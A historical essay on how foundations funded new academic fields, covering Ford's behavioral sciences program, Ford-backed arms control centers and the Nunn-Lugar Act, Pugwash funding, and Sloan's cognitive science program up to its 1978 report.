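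Hull worked at Yale's Institute of Human Relations, an earlier attempt by a foundation to unify the study of behavior. In 1929 Rockefeller gave it $4.5 million for ten years. For the first five years the money went directly to departments, senior professors took little interest in working together, and the institute achieved little. In 1935 the university put the funds under one director, and Hull's group began weekly seminars and joint projects. They produced a theory that combined Hull's account of learning with psychoanalysis, sociology and anthropology, but later experiments undercut most of Hull's laws. Rockefeller's support ended in 1949. Members of the institute had considered calling their theory "behavioral science" but rejected the name because people might confuse it with behaviorism, a school of psychology, as later happened with Ford's label.

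Ford never settled what "behavioral sciences" covered. McPeak told the trustees it meant sociology, anthropology and psychology, but at other times the staff applied it to any social science that used scientific methods. Political science and economics already belonged to Ford's program areas for democracy and the economy, and Pooley suspects that the three-discipline definition was an excuse for the way officials had already divided the fields. In June 1951 the planners still listed getting a definition from Marquis as a task, but there is no evidence that he wrote one.

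In 1972 Marquis said he would no longer defend such a narrow approach and would include policy and history. He described himself as having been "young, eager, overconfident" at the time of the study.

### Berelson and the universities

Ford began funding the behavioral sciences before it had a program director or had defined the field. In the summer of 1950 it announced grants of $100,000 to $300,000 to 13 universities, which had not applied for them, to review and develop their work on human behavior. Including administration, the grants came to $3 million. Hauptmann (2009), in *The Constitution of Behavioralism*, cites letters between Ford and the University of California as evidence that the foundation had started the discussion. Yale and Chicago spent some of the money on routine expenses, and Harvard spent some on overhead. Ford's staff guessed that at least a quarter of the total had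 gone to purposes they had not intended. Berkeley left its $300,000 untouched for eight years.

The program had powerful opponents at the foundation. Paul Hoffman, who became president in late 1950, called the behavioral sciences a "good field" in which to "waste millions and get nothing". Robert Hutchins, one of Hoffman's associate directors, thought the plan was "utter nonsense". Hutchins was a former president of the University of Chicago who had helped to start Yale's institute in the 1920s but had since turned against quantitative social science. Gaither, whom the trustees had put in charge of the fifth area, continued the planning with Marquis and Hans Speier, the head of RAND's social science division.

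In August 1951 they hired Bernard Berelson, a library scientist who studied public opinion and the mass media, to run the program. Hutchins insisted the foundation record that he had nothing to do with the appointment. Gaither and Berelson spent the fall asking scholars around the country for criticism, revised their plan five times, and won the trustees' approval early in 1952.

Berelson's first years show how hard it is to reform a university with money. In 1953 he gave $50,000 each to Chicago, Harvard, Michigan, North Carolina and Stanford for fuller studies of themselves, with panels of outside scholars to review the results. The committees examined research, teaching, staff and administration. Stanford's issued its report in July 1954, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the Stanford Survey of the Behavioral Sciences Records*. Michigan's committee said the meaning of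 "behavioral sciences" was "neither precise nor stable". Berelson later called the exercise a failure and blamed his own amateurishness. He thought it had angered many people, who felt that Ford was sending outsiders to push them around and that they had to cooperate to get its money.

Weaver had avoided this problem in biology because he funded people who already wanted to do the work or whom he had persuaded individually. Ford paid presidents and committees to take an interest in a subject that few of their professors had asked for. Although Gaither's planners had studied the Yale institute, Ford also repeated the mistake of its first five years by giving money to institutions before anyone there had a reason to use it as the funder wished.

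The program had better results with individuals. It paid the Social Science Research Council to run summer courses in mathematics for social scientists, open to both students and professors. The courses required only one semester of college mathematics, and the organizers hoped mathematics would become a common language for all the disciplines. According to the Ford Foundation, by 1956 it had also awarded research grants to 63 scholars in the behavioral sciences, including the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Claude Lévi-Strauss. Berelson made his own lists of promising people and then asked specialists about them. In early 1957, for example, he sent Mead a short list of possible fellows and encouraged her to criticize it, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

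### The center near Stanford

The program's largest project began as a plan for a school. Paul Lazarsfeld, a sociologist at Columbia, drew up a proposal with his colleague Robert Merton for an institute that would train advanced graduate students and junior scholars in social research. Herbert Simon, a political scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, Edward Shils, a sociologist at Chicago, and others opposed the plan and won. Berelson recalled that the idea of a center had almost died when Samuel Stouffer, a Harvard sociologist who had led the army's wartime research on soldiers, spoke up for it at a crucial meeting and convinced several senior Ford officials.

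Frank Stanton, president of the broadcaster CBS, had helped Lazarsfeld develop the idea. In an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006), Stanton remembers Gaither telling him that Lazarsfeld was not the person to run the center and asking him to chair its board. Stanton was so busy with television that he had forgotten the plan.

Ford's announcement still gave training an important place. *Buck and Sears Directing Behavioral Study*, a news article from February 1953, cites a foundation planning group that had found a "critical shortage of highly trained men". It adds that the center would let established scholars and faculty members study there. By the time the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences opened in 1954, under the education researcher Ralph Tyler, this second purpose had become the main one. Tyler invited scholars from around the country and released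 them from teaching, usually for a year, to read, write and talk to one another. The planners hoped that people from different disciplines would work together, and several fellows in the 1950s reported that this was one of the center's main attractions.

Berelson had wanted a "seminal spearhead" for the new science. He complained that the center became "a kind of retreat" and blamed Tyler. He was probably right about the result but unfair to Tyler, since other scholars had already defeated the training school. Gaither, by contrast, called the center the most successful venture Ford had ever undertaken, Stanton recalled in another part of the interview held by Columbia University Libraries. Stanton thought this was because, unlike some of Ford's bigger projects, it had brought only good will and positive results. Berelson and Gaither judged the center differently because Berelson was trying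 to change what social scientists did, while Gaither, who had become the foundation's president in March 1953, needed grants that made friends.

The center cost $10.35 million, including its endowment. That was about a quarter of the program's spending on the highest estimate of the total, and more than 40 percent on the lower ones. Pooley gives the highest, almost $42 million, from an appraisal that McPeak wrote for the foundation in 1961. Hauptmann gives about $24 million for 1951 to 1957, and Science for the People's *Ford Foundation and Social Control* gives over $23 million. McPeak may have counted commitments that the others left out.

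If Ford had spent the $10.35 million on training instead, it could have trained at least 600 people, since its area studies fellowships cost at most about $17,000 for each doctoral student. That would have been a large group for a movement whose planners complained of a shortage of researchers. But they would have been a single generation, while the endowment has helped to keep the center going for 70 years. The center also didn't need to persuade its fellows. It gave professors free time and didn't ask their universities to change anything, which probably explains why it made so few enemies, while Berelson's self-studies, which had asked for a great deal, made many.

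### Why Ford closed the program

Congress investigated tax-exempt foundations in 1952 and again in 1954, when a special House committee under Carroll Reece of Tennessee held hearings. Witnesses and staff members could do damage there with very little evidence. For example, the record of Reece's hearings lists Berelson among Ford's "dubious staff" because he had once served on a University of Chicago committee that welcomed Hewlett Johnson, an English clergyman known as the "Red dean" of Canterbury for his Soviet sympathies.

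Marquis had chosen the new label partly to protect the program from charges of socialism, but critics on the right made them anyway. They also attacked the program's claim to objectivity as a science without morals. The historian Mark Solovey, in *Shaky Foundations*, describes many attacks from this period on social scientists as leftist agitators. In Pooley's account, the investigations and the controversy over a few of the program's grants made the trustees nervous, and they closed it in 1957, when Gaither was no longer president and could not dissuade them.

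Berelson thought the program had caused some of its own trouble. Its name was unfamiliar, and it disturbed people because they associated it with a rich and powerful foundation. In his final report, he added that the program had started projects itself instead of waiting for requests, had refused to give departments unrestricted money, and seemed to some people to have a "line". He was disappointed and defending six years of work, but these points are more believable because they count partly against his own management.

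The order of events helps separate the causes of the program's end. Hoffman and Hutchins had left by 1953, so their hostility delayed the program but did not end it. Reece's hearings took place in 1954, the year the center opened, and the program continued for three more years. Gaither gave up the presidency in October 1956, and the trustees ended the program the following year. Berelson believed that the program would probably never have started without Gaither, who he said had protected it from critics inside and outside Ford. Pooley reports that Solovey agrees that Gaither supported the program but doubts how much his support achieved as political pressure grew. Both can be right if the pressure had already convinced the trustees and Gaither only postponed their decision. McPeak, who supervised Berelson from 1953, was still at Ford when the program ended, so an ally below the president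 was not enough to save it.

The program's weak results also made it vulnerable. In his own five-year report, Berelson described the self-studies and other efforts to bring disciplines together as "particularly disappointing", and trustees could have cited this as a reason to close the program. Congressional pressure explains why they wanted to end it, but it might have survived if grateful universities had supported it.

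The historian Hunter Crowther-Heyck places the closure within a longer change in research funding, an account Pooley also accepts. In the early Cold War, foundations and the military paid for large interdisciplinary projects, which a small number of well-connected brokers arranged. From the early 1960s, other funders, who preferred basic research within a single discipline, began to replace that system. This change came too late to have caused Ford's decision, but it suggests that Berelson's kind of program would soon have had trouble finding allies even if the trustees had kept it.

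Ford eased its exit from the behavioral sciences with a final round of grants. Berkeley received $75,000 on condition that it spend $50,000 of its own on behavioral research, a small attempt to shift the funding to the university.

### What lasted

The "behavioral sciences" label did much better without Ford than expected. Pooley counted the articles and reviews containing "behavioral science" or "behavioral sciences" in JSTOR, a large database of academic journals.

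| Years | Articles and reviews |
|---|---|
| 1945–49 | Under 15 |
| 1950–54 | Almost 125 |
| 1955–59 | 1,130 |
| 1960–64 | Over 2,000 |
| 1965–69 | Over 4,500 |

The count is not adjusted for the growing number of journals, which explains some of the rise but not a jump of this size in the early 1950s. Pooley also checked whether other people who had used the phrase might be responsible, and found that no more than three items in any year up to 1955 had a connection with Bentley, Hull, Miller or the philosopher Charles Morris. Some scholars adopted the phrase with little enthusiasm. Gordon Allport, a Harvard psychologist, said in 1955 that he was not entirely happy with it but would not object, in case psychology, which he compared to Cinderella, missed her ride in the foundation's golden coach.

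The best evidence that the program changed research, as well as spreading a name, comes from political science, which Ford's officers considered less scientific than psychology and made no effort to favor. At Stanford, the provost, Frederick Terman, wanted professors who could win outside grants. When the political science department needed a theorist in 1957, it recommended both Mulford Sibley, a traditional scholar, and Heinz Eulau, a behavioralist, meaning someone who studied voters and opinion with surveys and looked for general laws. Terman started his own search for a prominent behavioralist. The university hired both of the department's candidates in 1958 but later denied Sibley tenure, while Eulau stayed for the rest of his career. By 1964 Stanford had hired two more leading behavioralists. Rebecca Lowen, whose history of Stanford is Hauptmann's source for this case, thinks the department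 would have remained more varied if the faculty had made most of the hiring decisions.

Hauptmann also shows how new institutes kept the work going after the program closed. Berkeley used its delayed grant mainly to set up a survey center and a center for social theory. Their parent institute gave small grants to professors, and in 1960 its director, Herbert Blumer, asked whether the research centers should try to influence departments' hiring. The new institutes depended on outside money far more than departments did, so they had a strong reason to follow funders' priorities.

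This movement began before Ford had any plan for it. Political scientists had studied political behavior since the 1920s. During the Second World War, hundreds of social scientists worked on propaganda and morale in government agencies, where they learned to use surveys and work in teams and became confident in quantitative research. Carnegie was supporting similar work, and Hauptmann (2018), in *Carnegie, Ford, and the Rapid Rise of Behavioral Approaches*, finds that Carnegie succeeded with a very different strategy. Ford's main effect in political science was probably to speed up a change already under way and give it institutional homes.

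That change had drawbacks that Marquis had not foreseen. He had wanted a practical social science whose researchers diagnosed problems as doctors do. The Social Science Research Council essay *Early Cold War Research and the Enduring Relevance Question* argues that the efforts of Parsons and his allies to make social science rigorous undermined area studies and left political science with little to offer policymakers.

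The program did not produce a unified science, though it may have helped create a common outlook. Berelson argued in 1968 that psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists were mostly seeking the same thing, tested generalizations about how people behave, and Hauptmann credits Ford with the striking similarity of what many social scientists wanted in the 1950s and 1960s. Shared results were much harder to produce. Berelson asked Merton, Lazarsfeld, Simon and other prominent scholars to write inventories of what their fields had established, but none of them worked out. In 1964 he published one himself with Gary Steiner, which a reviewer in *Scientific American* suggested calling "The Nature of Intellectual Failure in the Behavioral Sciences".

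Economists are an even clearer case. They liked mathematics and wanted to resemble natural scientists as much as anyone, yet Pooley and Solovey (2010), in *Marginal to the Revolution*, found that they largely ignored the movement. Economists had their own Ford money for basic research, so they had no financial reason to join. The historian Roger Geiger concluded that the program's successes mostly strengthened what the disciplines were already doing. Fontaine (2020), in *Calling the Social Sciences Names*, adds that the label expressed a wish to cooperate but also helped disciplines distinguish themselves from one another.

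The movement lost influence from the 1960s as the funding changed and as revelations such as those about Project Camelot made Cold War research suspect on campus. The name survives in the titles of journals and associations, and in government. In 2015 President Obama formally established a Social and Behavioral Sciences Team to improve federal programs. His order defined behavioral science insights as findings from psychology and behavioral economics about how people make decisions. It did not mention sociology or anthropology, two of the three disciplines McPeak had named to Ford's trustees in 1950.

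## Ford and university centers for arms control

In 1973, Ford began paying universities to train experts in arms control, in which rival states negotiate limits on their weapons. Harvard, Stanford, Cornell and MIT all received money. Ford's purpose was narrower than it had been with the area studies centers. It wanted a new generation of specialists who understood nuclear weapons well enough to advise governments about them. The Harvard center still exists under another name, and its researchers can credibly claim to have influenced at least one important law, although other foundations paid for that work.

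### Bundy, Doty and the first grants

The plan came from McGeorge Bundy, Ford's president, and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist. Both worried that the experts of the Second World War generation would retire without successors. In a story people at Harvard still tell, they worked out the idea over a pitcher of martinis at a summer meeting on arms control in Aspen, Colorado, and sketched it on a napkin. Steven Miller, who directs the center's international security program and collected these recollections, warns that some may be inaccurate.

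Ford's board appropriated $4.5 million in March 1973, on the advice of consultants Bundy had brought together. Ford approached the universities itself, and Bundy bypassed most of the foundation's normal procedures. Ford's annual report lists the first recipients as Harvard, Cornell, MIT and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva. Carl Kaysen, a former MIT professor and government adviser, later recalled that Stanford received a similar grant at about the same time. Stanford's grant probably began a little later, since its third interim report to Ford covers the year from March 1976.

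Harvard's grant was $3 million and Cornell's was $400,000 over five years. If both came out of the $4.5 million, only $1.1 million remained for the other recipients.

The largest grant went to Harvard because Bundy had been a dean there. Harvard's scholars knew Ford well enough that they spent little time on written proposals, and the foundation had already paid for an arms control study group of Harvard and MIT professors in the early 1960s. Outsiders had no chance to compete. But the universities were already interested in arms control, whereas Ford had pushed the behavioral sciences on reluctant universities. Doty already wanted a center, and at Cornell the chemist Franklin Long had founded a Peace Studies Program in 1970, three years before Ford's grant.

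### Why scientists took the lead

Doty and Long were both chemists who had advised the government on weapons. Doty served on a disarmament committee at President Eisenhower's invitation in 1960. Long sat on Eisenhower's science advisory committee and later helped run the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Diplomats relied on scientists to answer the many technical questions in a negotiation, such as whether a satellite could detect a violation or whether one missile could shoot down another.

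Scientists also had contacts in the Soviet Union that few other Americans had. Doty had attended the first Pugwash conference, a 1957 meeting of scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and he counted the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa as a close friend. Ford supported a related series of meetings, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. While working for President Kennedy, Bundy had opposed informal contacts of this kind proposed by the physicist Leo Szilard, a well-known maverick. He was more comfortable with Doty and his colleagues.

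Despite Long's technical standing, President Nixon dropped his nomination to direct the National Science Foundation after learning that Long opposed missile defenses. A university post gave scientists like him a place to work whichever party was in power.

Stanford was a partial exception. John Lewis, a political scientist who specialized in China, founded the center there after moving from Cornell. But the biologist Joshua Lederberg wrote the introduction to Stanford University's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation*, and he was surprisingly frank with the program's funder. He thought the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the main negotiations between the superpowers, had at best pushed both sides to improve their weapons instead of adding more. At worst, the agreed maximum had also become a minimum. Perhaps the real benefit was the talks themselves, because each side learned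 what the other feared. Lederberg also admitted that researchers had few tools, if any, for judging whether Soviet planners meant to fight and win a nuclear war. The main charge against arms control at the time was that they did.

He also relayed a political objection from the scholar Hedley Bull, that a bargain between superpowers tends to protect the existing distribution of power and so may come at the expense of smaller countries. Critics on the left made a similar complaint about the whole field. They saw arms control as a conservative substitute for disarmament, since both superpowers kept accumulating tens of thousands of warheads while they negotiated.

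### Fellows, a journal and advice

Harvard's Program for Science and International Affairs supported 11 graduate and postdoctoral fellows in its first year, 1973–74. A year later it had 21 research fellows and a directing staff of four under Doty. Ford had asked for the program to train fellows, and more than 400 passed through in its first 25 years, about 16 a year.

The program also started a journal, *International Security*, in 1976, which gave scholars of the subject a place to publish. Lederberg was already citing an article from it in his report to Ford. In 1985 the MacArthur Foundation in Chicago, which was becoming the main private funder of research on nuclear weapons, included the journal in the first round of a $25 million program. Ruth Adams, who ran the MacArthur program, told The Harvard Crimson that the journal was "the most important in the field" and that very few of the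 awards had gone to publications. She was defending her own grant, but specialized journals do tend to outlast the projects they report on if they remain funded.

In the mid-1980s, Stanford began a fellowship for mid-career scientists, who until then had had few chances to study arms control, according to Spangenburg's *How to Study Arms Control*. The astronaut and physicist Sally Ride joined the program after leaving NASA in 1987.

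Ashton Carter of Harvard's center and William Perry of Stanford's each became secretary of defense. As evidence of the centers' value, their appointments have the same weakness as Weaver's count of Nobel laureates, because the centers may simply have recruited well. Perry had been a senior Pentagon official before he joined Stanford's center, which gave him a place to keep working on arms control between government jobs.

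Cornell's program had a smaller budget, was far from Washington and produced critics rather than officials. In the 1980s its physicists argued that President Reagan's planned missile defense, known as Star Wars, would not work and would make nuclear war more likely. They and colleagues at the University of Illinois organized a boycott of the research, and by 1987 more than half the physicists in the country's top 20 departments had pledged not to take part.

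### What an endowment secured

In 1977 Ford, which had been making smaller annual grants, gave Harvard another $4 million to turn Doty's program into the Center for Science and International Affairs. Part of the money went into a permanent endowment. The Harvard Crimson reported that the center would be the first of six large research centers in the Kennedy School of Government. The center's subjects now included energy and national science policy as well as arms control, so it would still have work if governments stopped negotiating. In 1997 the Belfer family endowed it again, and it took their name.

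Cornell's endowment was much smaller. In 1978, as the first grant ran out, Ford offered $500,000 if Cornell added $250,000. Cornell also had to give the program $30,000 a year on top of the endowment's income, and to raise that amount as its own budget grew. The university's president accepted and promised to look for more endowment, but Cornell never made the annual payments. When Judith Reppy, a researcher in the program, discovered this commitment, a vice president wrote in a 1983 memo that the university might be "delinquent", but later attempts to make the administration pay also failed.

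The sums were small for a university but not for the program. Ford's first grant had averaged $80,000 a year. At a payout of 5 percent, a $750,000 endowment produces $37,500 a year. Cornell's $30,000 would have raised the program's income to $67,500, fairly close to what Ford had been paying. Without it, the income was less than half of Ford's earlier support.

Ford had written careful conditions but did not enforce them. The staff who had negotiated the agreement moved on, the foundation's interests changed, and nobody there had a strong reason to confront a grantee over an old promise. Ford could have paid the money out year by year as Cornell met its obligation, though this would have meant staying involved for longer.

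MacArthur had similar trouble in 2002, when it offered to fund new university posts for scientists working on security policy, provided the universities paid for them afterward. Many recipients used the money for existing posts, though Cornell did create a new one this time.

### Pugwash and its funders

Pugwash, a related effort, had much less money than Ford's centers. Open Philanthropy commissioned two studies from the historian Paul Rubinson, one on foundations' role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and the other on Pugwash. Both are listed in its *History of Philanthropy*. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019), by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, quotes the Pugwash study at length. According to Karnofsky, Rubinson found that philanthropy provided most of Pugwash's money and that there was hardly ever enough of it.

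The organizers wrote to wealthy people in several countries and received small contributions and refusals. Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist, finally paid for the first conference on condition that it met in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he had a country lodge. He became an embarrassment because he was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960 and wanted to speak at the conferences.

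Eaton called publicly for world peace and total disarmament, but the scientists preferred quiet statements on technical points, which they hoped governments would listen to. In September 1960 he told the press that his "Pugwash Scientists Conference" would next meet in Moscow because the State Department would not let Chinese physicists attend. According to the historian Carola Sachse, the three American members of the conferences' organizing committee reacted more angrily than officials in Washington did. The scientists eventually dropped Eaton and then struggled to replace his money.

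The American branch of Pugwash thought it needed $50,000 in 1963 but usually made do with about half that. In October 1965 it expected to be about $9,000 short. Ford then began to help, at one point with about $20,000 a year. Harvard's first grant for Doty's program was about 150 times that annual amount.

Rubinson credits Pugwash with considerable influence for such a small organization. He associates it mainly with the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defenses. For both treaties, he cites people closely involved in the negotiations who credited the conferences.

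The origins of the ABM Treaty are better documented. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, describes conversations in 1964 in which American scientists told their Soviet counterparts that missile defenses would not stop a determined enemy. The argument was not obvious, because a defense seems harmless at first. The treaty followed eight years later, after the American government had adopted the idea as its negotiating position and the Soviet government had accepted it. The scientists supplied an argument that both governments later found useful, but the 1964 talks cannot explain why the governments took it up when they did. Ford's university centers cannot explain the timing either, because they opened after the treaty.

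Rubinson thinks Pugwash may have influenced Soviet policy most in the 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who led the conferences for decades, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. Two of Gorbachev's advisers, Georgii Arbatov and Yevgeny Velikhov, had links with the conferences. But Gorbachev may have said this to be polite to a visitor, and the historian Lawrence Wittner, whom Rubinson also cites, credits the antinuclear movement as a whole. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell, used the archives of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry in Moscow. In a review for ISSF, an online forum on international security, he says he was able to learn "something of the impact" on Soviet policy from them.

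Rubinson (2016) credits scientists with less influence in the United States. *Redefining Science*, his book about American antinuclear scientists, concludes that the government withstood their efforts and came to treat science as a purely technical activity that served national security. The two judgments are compatible because Pugwash could change Soviet policy by convincing a few advisers with access to the leader, whereas American scientists had to compete with the armed services, Congress and other scientists who wanted the weapons.

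Estimates of Pugwash's importance vary widely. Karnofsky thought it looked like an impressive case of philanthropy reducing a global danger, but he was relying on a literature review and wanted to know more. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), who have written a book about Pugwash, refer to its "modest impact on world politics". Some historians doubt that its aims were good. Mark Kramer, who edited a collection of new research on Pugwash, called the goal of a world without nuclear weapons "deeply misguided".

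### The Nunn-Lugar Act

The best test of the university centers is the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of December 1991, usually called the Nunn-Lugar Act after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and its nuclear weapons were spread across several republics about to become independent. The act let the United States use part of its defense budget to help secure and destroy the weapons. The program that grew out of it, Cooperative Threat Reduction, still exists.

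Michael Krepon writes in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that there was no plan for these weapons until researchers at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, produced one, with money mainly from MacArthur, the Carnegie Corporation and smaller foundations. MacArthur Foundation's *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* also credits the institutions the foundation supported with paving the way for the program. Carnegie Corporation (2012) traces the groundwork to its grants of the 1980s under its president, David Hamburg, for research on avoiding nuclear war. Krepon was asking donors for more money and the foundations were describing their own success, so all three had reason to overstate the effect of the grants.

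In November 1991, Carter, Miller and two colleagues at Harvard's center published "Soviet Nuclear Fission". They warned that the Soviet arsenal might break up along with the state that controlled it, and proposed that the United States cooperate with the Soviets to prevent this. The historian Ben Soskis, who reviewed the literature on the act for Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report*, found that the Harvard report had played a significant part in convincing Nunn, Lugar and their Senate colleagues that the danger was urgent and that cooperation was the right response. Carnegie and MacArthur had funded the task force that produced the report.

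This evidence is unusually direct because a foundation paid for a particular piece of work, two senators read it or heard its argument, and a law followed within weeks. The senators' own staff also could not easily have matched the authors' expertise in the time available.

The report's influence is harder to trace beyond that point. Nunn was already thinking about the problem before he saw it. Earlier that fall, he and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had proposed using $1 billion of the defense budget to help the Soviet Union, but they gave up because too few members of Congress would support it. The researchers may therefore have mattered most by giving Nunn a narrower proposal and a better argument for it, focused on the safety of Americans. It is unclear whether he could have found another in time. The collapse of the Soviet Union would have forced the government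 to address the problem anyway, though perhaps after a warhead had gone missing.

Ford contributed less directly, by creating the center where the authors worked. They might have done the same research elsewhere, as their colleagues at Brookings did without a Ford center for arms control. But Ford made sure that such people had posts and colleagues when the crisis came, eighteen years after the first grant. Nobody could have written a project grant for this problem in 1973.

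The centers also gained influence when Carter and Perry joined the Defense Department in 1993 and helped carry out the program they had recommended. The program still depended on officials in Russia and the other republics letting Americans near their weapons, and the centers' researchers had little control over that.

### When the foundations left

Most large foundations lost interest in security research in the early 1990s, when the Cold War ended. Ford turned to social justice and education at home. MacArthur stayed longer but widened its program to include migration, refugees and the environment, and ended its general support for Cornell's program. By then MacArthur had spread its money broadly, giving $133 million to 655 recipients in Adams's seven years as director, including anthropologists and sociologists who had not previously worked on war.

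After the attacks of September 11, 2001, funding returned, but the new funders had different aims. The Defense Department funded social scientists through its Minerva program from 2008 to 2025. The foundations of the libertarian businessmen Charles and David Koch, who wanted the United States to fight fewer wars, spent about $25 million on university security centers between 2015 and 2019. Harvard and MIT accepted $3.7 million from them in 2017. Cornell's program decided not to ask for Koch money, partly because its members feared it would come with political conditions. Miller defended Harvard's decision, arguing that the money would otherwise go to less competent or less scrupulous scholars.

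The Hewlett Foundation ran a limited program that made 128 grants worth $24.7 million over seven years, according to an evaluation, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative*. Five organizations received 53 percent of the money. As the program closed, Hewlett increased its grants for strengthening the grantees as organizations. This exit was more considerate than most, but the grantees still had to look for new donors in a field with very few.

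MacArthur took the opposite approach, spending $100 million from 2015 to 2020 on a "big bet", mostly to keep the materials for nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands. Its evaluators reported in 2021 that the number of weapons had not changed significantly, that international controls were considerably weaker than in 2015, and that they could not see clearly how the grants would achieve the foundation's long-term goals. Those are harsh tests for a private donor, since no grant to a university or research institute could have stopped the United States from leaving its nuclear agreement with Iran or its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles during those years. MacArthur would have learned more about its own performance by asking a narrower question, such as whether officials used the grantees' work. Even then it might have found little evidence, since the Wilson Center, a Washington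 research institute, describes the evidence that foundations succeed in spreading their ideas as "often fragmentary".

MacArthur then left the field. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reported that its final grants would total about $30 million through 2023. Some people in the field believe the evaluation persuaded the foundation to leave, while others blame changing priorities and internal politics. Private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear security between 2014 and 2020, and MacArthur's big bet alone accounted for roughly a third of that.

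The older university centers were better protected than most grantees because they had endowments, professors on university salaries, or both. They also continued to attract funders. In 2022, as MacArthur was leaving the field, it announced a research network to rethink nuclear deterrence, the theory that the threat of retaliation prevents attack. For this it chose a project at Harvard's center that it had funded since 1987, mostly for work based on that theory.

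## Sloan's centers for cognitive science and theoretical neurobiology

The Sloan Foundation twice paid universities to bring together people who studied the mind and the brain in separate departments. Its cognitive science program, begun about 1977, funded efforts at several universities to help psychologists, linguists, computer scientists and others learn from one another. In 1994 it started centers for theoretical neurobiology at five institutions, where young physicists and mathematicians worked in brain laboratories. Cognitive science gained a society, a journal and many degree programs, but researchers still dispute whether it became a single field. The neurobiology centers had a narrower aim, and the scientists who worked in them mostly think the centers achieved it.

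### The Harvard Center for Cognitive Studies

Cognition includes perceiving, remembering, reasoning and using language. In the 1940s most experimental psychologists in the United States avoided the subject. They were behaviorists, who held that psychology should study only behavior because scientists cannot observe thought. Computers brought researchers back to studying the mind. A computer holds information in a coded form and changes it step by step according to rules, and researchers began to ask whether people do something similar when they recognize a word or solve a problem. Cognitive science grew out of theories of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* defines the field as "the interdisciplinary study of mind and intelligence".

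In *The cognitive revolution*, the psychologist George Miller (2003) dates the conception of cognitive science to September 11, 1956, the second day of a symposium on information theory at MIT. That day, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described their "logic machine", the linguist Noam Chomsky presented his theory of grammar, and Miller spoke about the limits of short-term memory. Miller left convinced that experimental psychology, linguistics and the computer simulation of thought were parts of a larger whole.

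In 1960 Miller and his colleague Jerome Bruner founded the Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard. Bruner obtained a grant from the Carnegie Corporation, and Bundy, then still a Harvard dean, gave them space. Both founders had worked across disciplines during the Second World War and wanted to do so again, but Harvard's departments had made this difficult. In 1945 two sociologists had blocked Bruner's appointment to their department because they thought his interests were too far outside sociology.

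The historian Jamie Cohen-Cole (2007), in *Instituting the science of mind*, found that visitors to the center traded ideas and methods in its early years. The visitors included Chomsky, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The directors and their patrons encouraged this exchange because they believed that creative scientists search widely for new tools. Several years later, once the research was well under way, people from different disciplines mostly worked in parallel. The center closed in 1972.

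Miller considered it a success because its young graduates became important psychologists who were not afraid to write about the mind. Their careers are good evidence that the Carnegie grant helped to change psychology, but much weaker evidence that it helped to create a new science from several disciplines, since the graduates he mentions went back to psychology.

### How Sloan chose the subject

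By the mid-1970s several universities were doing this kind of research under different names. Harvard called it cognitive studies, Carnegie Mellon called it information-processing psychology, and researchers at La Jolla, home of the University of California, San Diego, called it cognitive science. According to Miller, the name did not matter much until Sloan became interested in 1976. The foundation had just completed a neuroscience program that he describes as highly successful. Two of its vice presidents, Steve White and Al Singer, wanted the next program to bridge the gap between brain and mind, and they chose the label "cognitive science."

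Sloan had not yet settled what the program would cover. In 1977 Miller heard from Kenneth Klivington, a member of Sloan's staff. As Miller remembers it, Klivington had talked to Marvin Minsky and others at MIT and was considering recommending that Sloan invest in artificial intelligence. Miller argued, "shamelessly" by his own account, that the money would then be spent on computers, and that artificial intelligence was only part of a much larger movement. He proposed including at least six disciplines. He considered psychology, linguistics and computer science central, and neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy peripheral.

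Miller's timing was good because people were accusing Sloan of having become part of MIT's endowment, and the foundation welcomed a plan that would spread its money more widely. A broad definition solved this problem whether or not the six disciplines belonged together. Miller also had an interest in the outcome, because his own discipline was one of the three he placed at the center.

Sloan then assembled a committee from the different disciplines to describe the state of cognitive science and recommend what to do. It met once, in Kansas City. Everyone knew his own subject and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After some hours, the experts in one discipline were no longer willing to judge another. So each member summarized his own discipline, and Miller, Samuel Jay Keyser and Edward Walker patched the summaries into a report. After a second committee reviewed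 it, Sloan accepted the report and made grants to several universities on condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines.

Miller gives no total for the program. *Cognitive science*, a text on the philosophy website PhilPapers, refers to a "substantial infusion of funds" from Sloan. But the whole foundation was giving away only about $20 million a year in 1989, according to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*, so it probably spent far less on cognitive science than the $120 million Ford spent on area studies centers.

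### The 1978 report and its hexagon

The committee's report, *Cognitive Science in 1978*, gave the field a common objective: to discover "the representational and computational capacities of the mind" and how the brain carries them out. In a diagram, the committee placed the six disciplines at the corners of a hexagon and drew a line between two of them if researchers already had a well-defined area of work that used the tools of both. For example, psycholinguistics connected linguistics with psychology, computational linguistics connected linguistics with computer science, and research on the evolution of the brain connected anthropology with neuroscience. The committee found such work in eleven of the fifteen possible pairs.

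Researchers have found several faults with the hexagon. Miller himself called the division into six disciplines "institutionally convenient but intellectually awkward", because each had inherited its own way of looking at cognition by historical accident. The hexagon also gave all six the same standing, although he regarded three of them as peripheral. It left out subjects that later became important, such as how children's minds develop and how animals think.

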